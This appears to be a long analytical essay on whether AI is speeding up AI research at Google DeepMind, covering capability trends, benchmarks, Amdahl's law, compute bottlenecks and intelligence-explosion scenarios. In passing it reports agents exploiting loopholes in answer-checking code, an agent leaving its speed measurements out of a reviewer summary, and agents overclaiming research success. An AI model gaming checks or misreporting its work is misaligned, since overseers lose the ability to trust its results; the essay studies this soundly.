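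Later models could also help show whether Argon scored higher because of a single increase in compute or because research has become faster. If the cause was a single increase in compute, Argon's successors should stay about 0.3 points above the old trend. If research has become faster, their lead should keep growing, and at one and a half times the old speed it would reach 0.9 points a year after Argon. Compute could explain a lead that large only if it kept growing faster than it used to.

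Google's leaders have given more than one account of the causes. Kavukcuoglu later also credited recursive self-improvement, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts could be partly right, but if AI contributed much of Argon's lead, the strongest reason for discounting the score no longer holds.

METR had the data to examine the same question at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration there. This is not evidence about the cause of Argon's score, but it shows that a laboratory's internal records can be used to test an explanation based on compute.

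### The missing comparison

If Google is right about Argon and the underlying pace stayed at 0.1 points a month, progress did not become faster. The steady pace still doesn't show whether AI made research faster than it would otherwise have been, because nobody can observe Google DeepMind in 2026 without AI.

Other things changed during those two years. Google had more compute, and probably more researchers, to put into new models. But improvements may also have become harder to find, since researchers tend to try the easiest ideas first. At least three histories lead to the same straight line:

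- More compute and staff made up exactly for harder problems, and AI made no difference. The pace stayed at 0.10.
- The pace would have fallen to 0.08 because the problems became harder, but AI made research 25% faster and brought it back to 0.10.
- More compute and staff would have raised the pace to 0.12, but reviewing and repairing AI's work slowed research by about 17%, so the pace stayed at 0.10.

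These figures are invented, but they show that the pace can stay flat whether AI helps, has no effect, or does harm.

The best defence of Google's inference is that most of these pressures are not new. Compute was already growing in 2024 and 2025, and researchers were already using up the easy ideas, so the trend from those years includes both effects. A speed-up in 2026 would have been hidden only if problems had started getting harder more quickly, or growth in compute and staff had slowed, by about the right amount and just when AI began to help more. That is unlikely if AI doubled the speed of research, because other causes would have had to halve it. It is much easier to believe for a speed-up of 10% or 20%, and Google did have trouble in 2026, including repeated delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro.

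Regulators and safety teams have to keep up with the actual pace of research, so a steady pace reassures them whatever produced it. Forecasters, however, need to know AI's contribution separately, because if AI is already making up for a slowdown, the pace could rise as soon as the models improve further or the slowdown ends.

### The delay before a better tool changes the score

The GCI measures finished models, and turning an idea into a finished model takes months. A better coding agent first has to help researchers run more experiments, and they then have to choose what to keep, train the large model and refine it. If this takes six months, a doubling of research speed in July 2026 would not have raised the scores before January 2027.

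The training schedule makes this a serious problem for Argon. The large run for Gemini 4 had begun by July, so the team must have settled the model's basic design by then. Agents' share of code changes was still rising between April and September. Extra help from agents late in that period could have affected the final stages of Argon's training, but hardly the research behind its design. Argon is therefore better evidence of how fast research was moving in early 2026 than in October.

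AI's help with post-training can reach a released model sooner, because post-training comes near the end of development. Google also released several Flash models during the year, so it had more frequent measurements than the large models alone would have provided, and the September measurement was still on the trend. Even with a delay, if AI had greatly accelerated research in 2025, the effect should have shown by October 2026.

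Google could shorten the delay by scoring unfinished models and successful small experiments. According to Lorica, METR's team at Anthropic reviewed performance data for unreleased as well as released models.

### Straight lines depend on the units

A steady gain in GCI points can look like acceleration on another scale, such as METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete. Ho and colleagues estimated that one more point of ability makes the horizon about 40 times as long. If so, three models half a point apart might have horizons of 1 hour, 6.3 hours and 40 hours. The two steps are equal in points, but the second is more than six times as large in hours.

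*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's time horizons double about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. This growth appears as a steepening curve on a graph of hours, but as a straight line on a graph that gives each doubling the same height. Neither graph can show by itself that AI is accelerating research, because the shape depends on the choice of scale.

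The choice of units can hide or create a gradual bend in the line, but not a sharp one. If the pace had suddenly doubled in April 2026, the line would bend sharply at that date on any reasonable scale, because changing the units stretches a graph smoothly and can't remove a corner. But one would expect a gradual change here, because AI's part in Google's work grew over two years. Google would have a stronger case if the pace were steady on several scales, including some that measure longer and less clearly defined work.

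A speed-up could also produce gains that the GCI doesn't measure. If researchers took half the usual time to find a way to make an equally capable model at a quarter of the cost, that would be real progress, but the model's score would stay the same. More frequent releases wouldn't necessarily steepen the trend either, because four models released over six months can end at the same score as two. Kavukcuoglu partly credited self-improvement for Google's faster launch schedule, so some of the effect he described could be missing from the GCI trend.

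### Who checked the finding

Google assessed itself. The safety report's contents list includes independent external safety testing under chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Under AI research, it includes the threat model and Google's two findings, but no outside testing. Outsiders may still have seen the evidence, but there is no named reviewer whose judgment the public could compare with Google's.

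Chan and colleagues point out that a company could understate automation because it fears government intervention. But Google sells AI coding tools, so it also has a reason to exaggerate what its models do for research. The finding goes against that commercial interest and public remarks by the company's co-founder, which makes it somewhat more credible than a claim of faster research would be.

Anthropic allowed a closer inspection. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks at the company. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal records of compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

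The same access led METR to question one of Anthropic's judgments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. An outside team at Google might likewise accept the main conclusion but disagree about how close the lab is to a significant speed-up.

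Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence that METR, the outside reviewer, found most informative, to keep confidential information from helping competitors. Readers have a second opinion from people who saw the data, but can't repeat the analysis themselves.

### What would measure acceleration better

Chan and colleagues propose fourteen measures of automation in AI research and its effects. Some come from experiments and staff surveys, and others from companies' records of daily work, staffing and spending. The share of code written by AI is not among the fourteen. The table lists the measures that would help most in assessing Google's finding.

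| Measure | What it would add | What Google is known to have published |
|---|---|---|
| AI's performance on research tasks | Which jobs the models could take over | Benchmark results |
| Trials comparing people, AI and mixed teams | A comparison with work done without AI | A 2022 trial of code autocomplete, but no such trial of AI research |
| Compute needed for a fixed level of ability | Progress in methods, apart from larger training runs | No known figure |
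| Staff reports of time saved | Where researchers notice a benefit | No known survey |
| Division of researchers' time | Whether saved hours go into experiments or checking | No known figure |
| Number of AI researchers | Whether each researcher achieves more | No known figure |
| Division of compute between activities | How much work agents do inside the lab | No known figure |
| Compute's share of research spending | Whether spending is shifting from people to machines | No known figure |
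| Actions that AI may take without approval | How far the lab trusts agents to work alone | A rule that people review every code change |

The remaining measures mostly concern oversight, such as whether reviewers catch errors and whether AI models try to sabotage experiments. Google covers part of this in the safety report, whose alignment chapter includes tests for cheating.

The third measure in the table, compute efficiency, would be the most direct improvement on the GCI. Suppose reaching a certain score took 100 units of compute in 2025, 50 in 2026 and 12.5 in 2027. The requirement halved once in the first year and twice in the second, so methods improved twice as fast in the second year, regardless of the size of the largest training run. The measure still can't show whether AI or people found the better methods, and the dependence on scale that complicates Argon's case applies here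 too. Laboratories may also have to train extra models for which they have no other use.

Trials come closest to providing the missing comparison. A laboratory would give the same research tasks to people working alone, AI agents working alone and people working with AI. The trials need expensive experts, whose skills vary from one trial to the next. They also measure only single tasks, and a team that finishes an experiment's code in half the time might still wait just as long for chips.

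Records of compute use could fill some of that gap. If agents do more of the research, a growing share of the lab's compute should go to running models for its own staff. Chan and colleagues suggest comparing this internal use with the compute that serves customers, since both would grow if the company were simply getting bigger. Surveys are easier to run but less reliable, because researchers may overestimate a tool's benefit when it is new and underestimate it once they take the tool for granted.

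Google probably has much of this information already. Companies track compute for planning, and staff numbers and spending for their accounts. Chan and colleagues recognize that some of it is commercially sensitive and suggest that companies share it confidentially with auditors or governments, or publish industry-wide totals. To test the explanation for Argon's lead and whether the trend has been steady since, an auditor could start with Argon's training compute, the lab's headcount and the GCI scores of unreleased models.

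Even a full set of measures might give little warning of a sudden change. AI could do almost all of the work while the need for people to set the research direction still held back progress. Chan and colleagues warn that automating that last job could then speed up progress dramatically while barely changing the measures of automation.

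## Which parts of AI research can Google's models already do?

Google's agents already write most of the code for its live systems, fix bugs, and speed up the programs that train new models. They are less dependable on long machine-learning tasks, and there is little sign that they can invent an important training method on their own. In the second finding of its safety report, Google says that some components of AI research are becoming automated but people remain involved.

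### Everyday work and human review

Google uses the agents mainly for programming and, according to 凤凰网, describes them as assistants that greatly increase efficiency. People still review every change before merging it into the shared code.

Company rules require review, so the requirement doesn't show what the agents can do. They are close to doing the job alone if reviewers approve nearly everything after a brief look, but they still depend heavily on people if reviewers send back a third of the changes.

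In the overnight trial, Weale and colleagues ran Argon twice on the same toolkit. The first time, they gave it a single paragraph asking that the toolkit add no noticeable delay to any agent. Argon wrote a speed test within 7 minutes, spent 70 minutes measuring and reading before editing anything, and found real causes of slowness. But it also changed a public data format, ran only 216 of the nearly 17,000 automated tests, and left its speed measurements out of the summary for reviewers.

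Before the second run, the engineers added the team's written guidelines and turned on a setting that kept the goal in view all night. This time Argon read 12 guideline files before it touched the code and ran all the tests. Three minutes before the 11-hour run ended, it was still checking its changes and found a bug in one of them. In one of the two improvements the engineers accepted, Argon changed the toolkit to pick out the parts it needed from a stored conversation before copying them, instead of copying the entire conversation first.

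People chose the goal, wrote down the team's habits and decided which proposals to keep, and Argon did the rest. Much of the improvement between the two runs probably came from the guidelines, which contained knowledge that Argon couldn't get from the code. Research teams also have a lot of this kind of knowledge, such as which small experiments tend to mislead, but it may be harder to write down.

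### Google RE-Bench

Google RE-Bench, the company's internal set of realistic machine-learning engineering tasks, is closer to the work of building models than speeding up a toolkit, which is ordinary software engineering. According to press accounts of the safety report, it has 74 tasks, and Google recorded 1,389 runs by Argon. Argon completed about half of them, compared with 27% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and Argon succeeded less often on longer tasks. Part of the improvement may come from Argon's larger size.

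RE-Bench, a public test with a similar name that METR published in 2024, gives an example of such a task. It has seven tasks in machine-learning research engineering. In one, the agent receives a program that trains a language model further on new examples, and must make it run faster without changing the result. The starting program scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so an agent that beats that solution can score above 1.

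METR also gave its tasks to 61 human experts. The best agents of the time scored about four times as high as people when both had two hours per task, but people gained more from extra time and scored about twice as high as the agents with 32 hours spread over several attempts. That comparison is now old, and by November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimization tasks. Without a human score on Google's own tasks, it is hard to judge how good a success rate of one half is, since most engineers may also fail some of them.

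The average also leaves open how Argon fails. It made almost 19 runs per task, and two very different patterns would produce a success rate of 50%:

- Argon always completes half of the tasks and never completes the others. Trying again gains nothing, and people have to do the rest.
- Argon has an even chance on every task. If an automatic test can recognize a correct result, three independent attempts raise the success rate to 87.5%.

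The truth is probably a mixture. In the second pattern, a reliable test makes a mediocre agent useful, because the agent can discard its failed attempts and submit only the one that worked. Without such a test, a person has to read all three attempts.

An accumulation of small risks would explain the drop on longer tasks. An agent with a 16% chance each hour of making a mistake it can't recover from would finish about half of all four-hour tasks but only a quarter of eight-hour ones. Whole research projects are longer still. If a project consisted of five tasks in a row, each with an even chance of success, and nobody corrected the agent's mistakes, it would complete about 3% of such projects. An engineer who steps in after each task can prevent most of those failures, which is one reason for people to stay involved even when agents do most of the work.

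Counting completed tasks also ignores how good the results are. A training program that runs 5% faster and one that runs twice as fast may both pass. In *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, Hu (2026) re-scored published runs from eight agent benchmarks and found that pass/fail grading hid large differences. On one, ALE-Bench, contest scores separated the ten best agents, but all ten tied when Hu graded them against the median human. In a new run of Terminal-Bench, models with equal pass rates differed more than tenfold on the quantity the tests ignored. Hu recommends partial credit based on ratios, with cost reported separately. If Google's tasks are pass/fail, Argon's advantage over Gemini 3.7 Flash could be larger or smaller than the two percentages suggest.

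### The survey of research leaders

Benchmarks don't capture some parts of research, such as deciding which ideas deserve scarce chips. According to press accounts of the safety report, Google also surveyed twelve of its senior research leaders, who see many projects and know which decisions they still make themselves. After the survey, Google reported the automation of "some components" of research but did not claim that agents could run it from start to finish.

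Twelve senior research leaders is a small sample, but its size may not be the main weakness. If Google had picked twelve people at random from a large group and all of them had agreed, up to 22% of the group could still have held a different view, at the usual 95% confidence level. But a laboratory doesn't have hundreds of senior research leaders, so twelve could be a good part of the total.

The leaders' position is a more serious problem. They see results and plans, but may not know how long a junior researcher spent repairing an agent's code before the results arrived. They work for a company that sells these models, which could make their ratings too generous. They might also underrate the models' ability to choose research directions, since few people like to report that a machine could do their own job as well as they do. These two biases work in opposite directions but may not cancel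 out.

In *AI in Science*, a broader study also from Google, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists from many fields and analyzed 15 million interactions with Gemini. Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day. On average they reported saving nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. They used general models like Gemini for analysis, coding and preparing manuscripts. They also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and a strong demand for ways to verify AI's output.

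This fits the idea that AI is better at producing ideas and code than at establishing which are right. But the scientists estimated the hours themselves, and most scientists don't build AI models. Company records can help check such estimates, though they may not settle the matter. At Anthropic, METR had both interviews and internal records, and researchers on both sides still found that much of the evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

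### AlphaEvolve and the training of Gemini

Gemini was helping to train Gemini well before Argon. In May 2025, Google DeepMind introduced AlphaEvolve, an agent that searches for better algorithms. Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, reported that it had already shortened Gemini's training. It works in a loop:

1. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change and writes an evaluator, a second program that scores any version of the first.
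2. AlphaEvolve selects some earlier versions with their scores and puts them into a prompt.
3. Gemini models propose edits. A small, fast model supplies a large number of ideas, and a bigger one supplies fewer but better ones.
4. The evaluator runs each new version and scores it, starting with quick tests that eliminate broken versions before they use much computing time.
5. AlphaEvolve stores the promising versions and returns to the second step.

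The store holds a variety of programs as well as the best one, because a mediocre version may contain an idea that is useful later. Gemini isn't trained during the loop. The program improves because the evaluator discards bad suggestions, so most of the models' suggestions can be wrong as long as a few are right.

AlphaEvolve worked on a kernel used to train Gemini. A kernel is a small program that does one type of calculation on a chip, and this one multiplies matrices, which are large tables of numbers. The matrices are too big for the chip's fastest memory, so the kernel divides them into blocks. The best way to divide them depends on their shape, so AlphaEvolve searched for a rule that chooses the blocks. The evaluator timed each proposed rule on half of a set of shapes from real use, and the team held back the other half to check that the rule also worked on shapes outside the search.

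The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. A 23% increase in speed cuts the kernel's running time by about 19%. If that saved 1% of total training time, the kernel had been taking up only about 5% of it.

That saves one day on a 100-day training run. The saving in engineers' time was more striking, since optimizing a kernel took days of automated experiments instead of months of expert work. AlphaEvolve also found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity worldwide. These gains are valuable at Google's scale but small compared with a doubling of research speed. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and noted that each improvement would take months to feed back into a better AlphaEvolve.

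In November 2025, a team that included the mathematician Terence Tao published results from using AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, and in December Google began offering it to some cloud customers. Tao said the agent was very good at finding loopholes in the code that checked its answers. Fast checking code allows thousands of attempts, so the agent will probably find any error that rewards bad solutions.

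Argon can now also do part of the job that AlphaEvolve left to engineers. In the toolkit trial, it wrote its own speed test from a general goal. This lets an agent take on more kinds of work, because nobody has to build an evaluator for each problem, but a reviewer has to check whether the test measures the right thing.

### When results take longer to check

Google's models have gone furthest on work such as kernels and bug fixes, where a computer can tell within seconds or minutes whether a change worked. To see why the speed of checking matters so much, suppose that one in every hundred of an agent's proposals is a real improvement, and that the agent tests them one after another.

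| Time to test one proposal | Average time to find an improvement |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1 hour | About 4 days |
| 1 day | 100 days |
| 1 week | Almost 2 years |

The agent is equally good in every row. A laboratory could run the week-long tests side by side and have an answer in a week, but it would need a hundred times as many chips during that week as it would to run them one at a time. When tests take this much time or computing power, one good proposal in a hundred is no longer enough, so the agent's judgment about what to try matters much more.

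Tests of new training methods are also noisier than tests of speed. Random variation can give two training runs of the same model slightly different scores. If a new method adds one point and repeated runs typically vary by one point, a team needs about eight runs with the method and eight without it before the difference is twice its standard error. An improvement in a small model may also disappear in a large one, and the team can find out only by training the large one.

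In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested agents on this harder kind of work. They say AI can already write research software, create datasets and optimize a defined metric, but their test, InnovationEval, requires an agent to discover a new training method by itself. They chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, from a recent paper the models had never seen. They then measured how much of that method's benefit the agents could match with their own ideas.

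The best attempts achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, although the agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. Owen and Bye subtitled their article "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", a warning against accepting an agent's report of success without checking it. That check may require another round of expensive experiments if the claim is about a training method, whereas an engineer can check a bug fix by running the tests.

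The result is early and covers only one method. The comparison is also demanding, because the human paper is a success picked from a field in which many ideas fail. A typical research team with the same budget might not have matched it either. The article came out four days before Argon's general release, so Argon was probably not tested. A stronger model may do better, but 15% is still far below how well agents do on well-defined engineering tasks.

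Part of the pattern could come from how people measure AI. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, so there is much more evidence about those tasks. They tested models on their staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standards they apply to people. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In February, when a colleague of theirs tried to automate his own job, AI had failed every task.

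The rise suggests that models can improve quickly even on work that needs a human grader, but the two sets of tasks differ, so it doesn't give a rate of progress. A score of 65% doesn't mean the models finished 65% of the jobs. A project plan can meet most of the criteria and still propose an experiment that can't answer the question, so someone has to redo the plan.

A laboratory's highest-level decisions are the hardest to check. If researchers choose a new architecture for the next large model, they may wait months to learn how well it works, and they will never see how the run would have gone with the alternative. A laboratory makes only a few such choices a year, so it has very few examples for training an AI model to make them or for testing whether the model chooses better than its researchers.

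## Why might research keep the same speed when most code is automated?

Writing code takes only part of the time spent on AI research. A laboratory can automate nearly all its coding and still finish projects only a little sooner if its researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments, checking results and deciding what to try next. A shortage of compute can limit the gain further. Experts disagree about whether these limits will last as AI takes over more of the other work.

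### Amdahl's law

In 1967, the computer scientist Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a computation helps only in proportion to the time that part used to take. The same rule applies to a research project:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

Here p is the share of research time spent on coding before AI, and s is how many times faster coding has become. If a project takes 100 days and coding takes 30 of them, p is 0.3.

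- If coding becomes twice as fast, it takes 15 days and the project takes 85. Research is 1.18 times as fast.
- If coding becomes ten times as fast, it takes 3 days and the project takes 73. Research is 1.37 times as fast.
- If coding takes no time at all, the project still takes 70 days. Research is 1.43 times as fast, and better coding tools can't raise it any further.

Google's 75% is the share of finished code that AI wrote, whereas p is the share of research time that people used to spend on coding, so the 75% shouldn't be used as p. Even if AI wrote all of a laboratory's code, p would still be 0.3. Using 0.75 instead would raise the ceiling on the speedup from 1.43 to 4.

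Nobody appears to have published a measurement of p, the share of work spent writing code, for AI research. For ordinary software development, Dubach (2026) puts it at 25% to 35%, which caps the overall speedup at 1.33 to 1.54 times. Research on large models probably involves more waiting, which would lower p, although p may be higher for the engineers who build the training software.

Gains of this size are hard to see in the GCI, Google's index of model ability. Even the full 43% gain would add only about 0.26 points in six months, slightly less than Argon's lead over the trend.

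The formula assumes that the steps follow one another and that faster coding leaves the other work unchanged, but neither assumption is quite true. An engineer who writes the next program while an experiment is running saves no calendar time by writing it faster. But when code takes less effort to write, researchers can build tools that weren't worth the trouble before, such as a simulation that rules out bad ideas before anyone uses chips to test them. That would shorten the other 70 days as well.

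### How much faster has coding become?

In early 2025, AI made some experienced programmers slower. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR ran with 16 developers. Each developer listed real tasks from software projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each one. The 246 tasks averaged two hours, and those where AI was allowed took 19% longer. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

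Screen recordings and interviews showed some of the reasons. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for five years on average, so they had a lot of knowledge that the AI lacked. This was a hard setting for AI, and the models, mainly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, are now long out of date.

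METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers, including ten from the first. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. By then, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might be assigned to do them without it. AI would probably have helped most on these tasks, so METR thinks the true gain was larger. In its February progress report, METR (2026) concluded that newer models materially speed up developers, but that this kind of trial has become unreliable.

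Other methods give higher figures and have different weaknesses. METR (2026) used records of coding sessions to estimate how much time seven of its own staff saved on tasks they did with Claude Code. The estimates ranged from 1.5 to 13 times, which METR treats as a soft upper limit on the real gain. METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. Their median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. One reason for the difference is that people use AI for extra tasks that it makes quick. A researcher may build an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the dashboard may hardly matter to the project.

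The table shows what Amdahl's formula gives for these results when p is 0.3. The calculation uses each result as a measure of coding speed, although the survey covered technical work in general.

| Evidence | Speed of coding (s) | Speed of research |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, early 2025 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Second trial, new developers | 1.04 | 1.01 |
| Second trial, returning developers | 1.22 | 1.06 |
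| Survey, median reported speed | 3 | 1.25 |
| Coding sessions of seven METR staff | 1.5 to 13 | 1.11 to 1.38 |

None of these studies covers Argon or its current rivals, so coding with AI is probably faster now than they found. But the value of s matters less as it rises. Going from three times as fast to instant coding would take research from 1.25 to 1.43 times its speed without AI. Research would gain more if AI sped up other kinds of work too. If coding stayed at three times as fast and AI also made another 30% of the work three times as fast, research would reach 1.67 times.

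### Labour and compute

Amdahl's law is about time, but a laboratory also has a limited number of chips. Economists treat research as the product of two inputs. One is labour, which includes thinking and coding by people or AI, and the other is compute for experiments. The result depends on how well extra labour can make up for a lack of compute. With equal weights on the two, a standard formula is:

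research output = (½ × Lʳ + ½ × Kʳ)^(1/r)

L is labour and K is compute, and both start at 1. The exponent r sets how easily one can replace the other. If r is −1, replacement is difficult, so ten times the labour gives 1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5), or 1.82 times the output, and unlimited labour gives only twice the output. As r approaches 0, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas function, which with equal weights is the square root of L × K. Ten times the labour then gives 3.16 times the output, and output can keep growing without limit as labour increases.

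Economists usually describe the same property with the elasticity of substitution, which equals 1 ÷ (1 − r). The inputs are complements if it is below 1, meaning that a shortage of one limits the value of the other, and substitutes if it is above 1. The table keeps compute fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with ten times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
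| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | No ceiling |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | No ceiling |

The top and bottom rows are close to two published estimates, which come from the same data. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the companies responded by using much more compute per employee, that suggests compute can replace labour. This method gives an elasticity of 2.58, which means the two are good substitutes.

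Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments instead of raw compute. Laboratories want to test ideas on models close in size to their best ones, and those models kept growing. If computing becomes ten times cheaper but a full-sized experiment needs 30 times as much of it, each experiment costs three times as much. In the real data, the price of a full-sized experiment rose faster than wages, and the estimated elasticity fell to about zero. On that estimate, adding researchers without running more large experiments would add nothing.

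Which result is right depends on whether research needs experiments near full size, and the data can't settle that. There are only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite a very different estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments took 90% of research and development compute and final training runs took 10%. The two estimates may use different definitions of research, but an error in the assumed ratio could badly distort the second result. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

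A laboratory could get a better answer by giving randomly chosen teams extra staff or chips and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this would be expensive and suggest instead asking managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

If labour and compute are complements, Google's explanation for Argon's high score becomes harder to interpret. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, ten times the labour gives 1.82 times the output and three times the compute gives 1.5 times, but both together give 4.6 times. Most of that combined gain depends on both increases, so it can't be credited to either one alone. Google could be right that Argon would not have beaten the trend without more compute, but the compute could also have achieved much less without AI's help in using it.

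### Waiting, reviewing, choosing and diagnosing

Experiments take time even when chips are plentiful. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by a Google DeepMind team that includes the company's co-founder Shane Legg, considers how AI might progress from human level to superintelligence, which it describes as more capable than large organizations of people. It notes that even digital researchers working at superhuman speed would have to run larger and larger experiments and wait for the results. Laboratories can shorten the wait with small experiments, as long as the results carry over to large models. If an experiment a thousandth of the full size is just as informative, the same chips can run a thousand times as many.

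Faster coding can increase the time spent on review. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had all grown several times faster than their output. Suppose that in the 100-day project, coding falls from 30 days to 3 and review rises from 10 days to 20. The project then takes 83 days, and research is 1.20 times as fast instead of 1.37. This is a real possibility at Google, which requires a person to review every change. Google could remove this limit on speed by letting agents approve one another's work, but it would lose a safety check.

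When code takes little effort to write, choosing the right questions becomes more important. A team that can program 100 experiments but has chips to run only 20 must reject 80, and a poorly chosen experiment wastes chips even if its code is good. AI may soon be able to make these choices too. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison by Anthropic in which its Claude Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for its 2025 models.

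Diagnosing a failed training run combines several of these difficulties. If a model stops improving after two weeks of training, the cause could be bad data, a faulty chip, an unstable setting or an error in the code. An agent can search the logs in minutes, but it may have to repeat part of the run to find the cause. AI also seems weaker at this kind of work than at optimization. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people at optimization problems, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours, but solve few complex debugging problems.

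The same pattern can appear inside the training software. The kernel that AlphaEvolve improved took up about 5% of Gemini's training time, so even a perfect version could have saved no more than that. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up while AI improves the parts it is good at, then slows when the other parts take up most of the time. Some parts also have a natural limit. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

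### The case for a software-driven explosion

Other researchers think AI could overcome these limits with better software alone. *AI accelerating AI progress*, a slide presentation from before GPT-5, gives an early version of the argument. It describes a model that can do all AI research. Once the model is trained, the chips that trained it could run it instead, producing about 40 million tokens a second. If each copy worked at ten tokens a second, that would be four million digital researchers. They could then make the software more efficient, which would let the same chips run more of them.

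The presentation answers three objections:

- Software improvements may become harder to find. A growing number of AI researchers might make up for this.
- Training a new model takes months. A laboratory could use a threefold gain in efficiency to cut a training run from three months to one, and many improvements, such as better tools and instructions, don't require a new model at all.
- Experiments take weeks or months. AI could design them better, run them at a smaller scale and look for improvements that don't need large tests.

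These replies show how progress might continue, but not that it would be fast. The presentation leaves that question open and describes an opposing view in which no amount of extra thinking could more than double the pace. The example with an elasticity of 0.5 has the same ceiling.

Genewein and colleagues add a stronger reply to the first objection. They cite a study which found that keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers today as in the 1970s. Training more people takes years and is expensive, but a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by moving chips from other work. Even if it moved none, the usual growth in chips and efficiency, which they put at about tenfold a year, would allow the same increase in a little over a year. They therefore think the growing difficulty of research may slow progress only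 slightly once AI can do the thinking. They add that the argument doesn't cover experiments, which AI researchers would also have to run.

Whether such a process speeds up depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. Suppose AI does all the research at a laboratory, which needs 12 months to double the efficiency of its software and can then run twice as many AI researchers. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the second takes 9 months and the third less than 7, so progress keeps accelerating. If each takes three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, so progress keeps slowing.

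Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that AI progress would keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI made them four times as productive, after a rise of about 16 points since early 2025, when AI's benefit was close to zero. That works out to about 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, they would have become roughly ten times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, but they also think the gain from each point is growing, so they don't rule out it reaching 15% soon.

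### Two camps and four models

At CSET's workshop, some participants expected AI to advance rapidly to far beyond human ability, and others expected it to level off while it was still worse than people at some important tasks. The two groups often misunderstood each other because they had different ideas of how automation works. The workshop report sorts these ideas into four models.

| Model | While people still do some of the research | The last human step |
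|---|---|---|
| Explosion | AI's boost starts at perhaps 20% and grows as AI takes on harder tasks | AI takes it over, and research becomes 100 or even 1,000 times as fast |
| Fizzle | AI automates more and more of the work | Even if AI takes it over, each improvement is too small to keep progress going |
| Amdahl's law | Some tasks speed up, but the others hold back the whole | AI never takes it over, and progress stays manageable |
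| Expanding pie | Progress may be very fast | There is always another, because research keeps requiring new kinds of human work |

Google's finding fits the early stage of all four, because even the explosion starts with a gain too small to show up quickly in the GCI.

New evidence may not settle the argument either, because each group can explain away the other's evidence. When AI models struggled to use a mouse and keyboard, people who expected slow progress could see a sign of limited intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could blame poor software that someone would soon fix. When AI automates more tasks, the second group sees momentum, while the first thinks these tasks were unusually easy to describe and check, so fast progress on them only means reaching the next obstacle sooner.

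The expanding pie model would become more plausible if AI freed researchers from coding and they kept finding new work that AI can't do. CSET also suggests measuring how long AI takes to move from engineering to running experiments, then to having ideas and setting a research strategy. If each step took less time than the last, that would count against the view that the remaining tasks are of a much harder kind.

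### After the last human step

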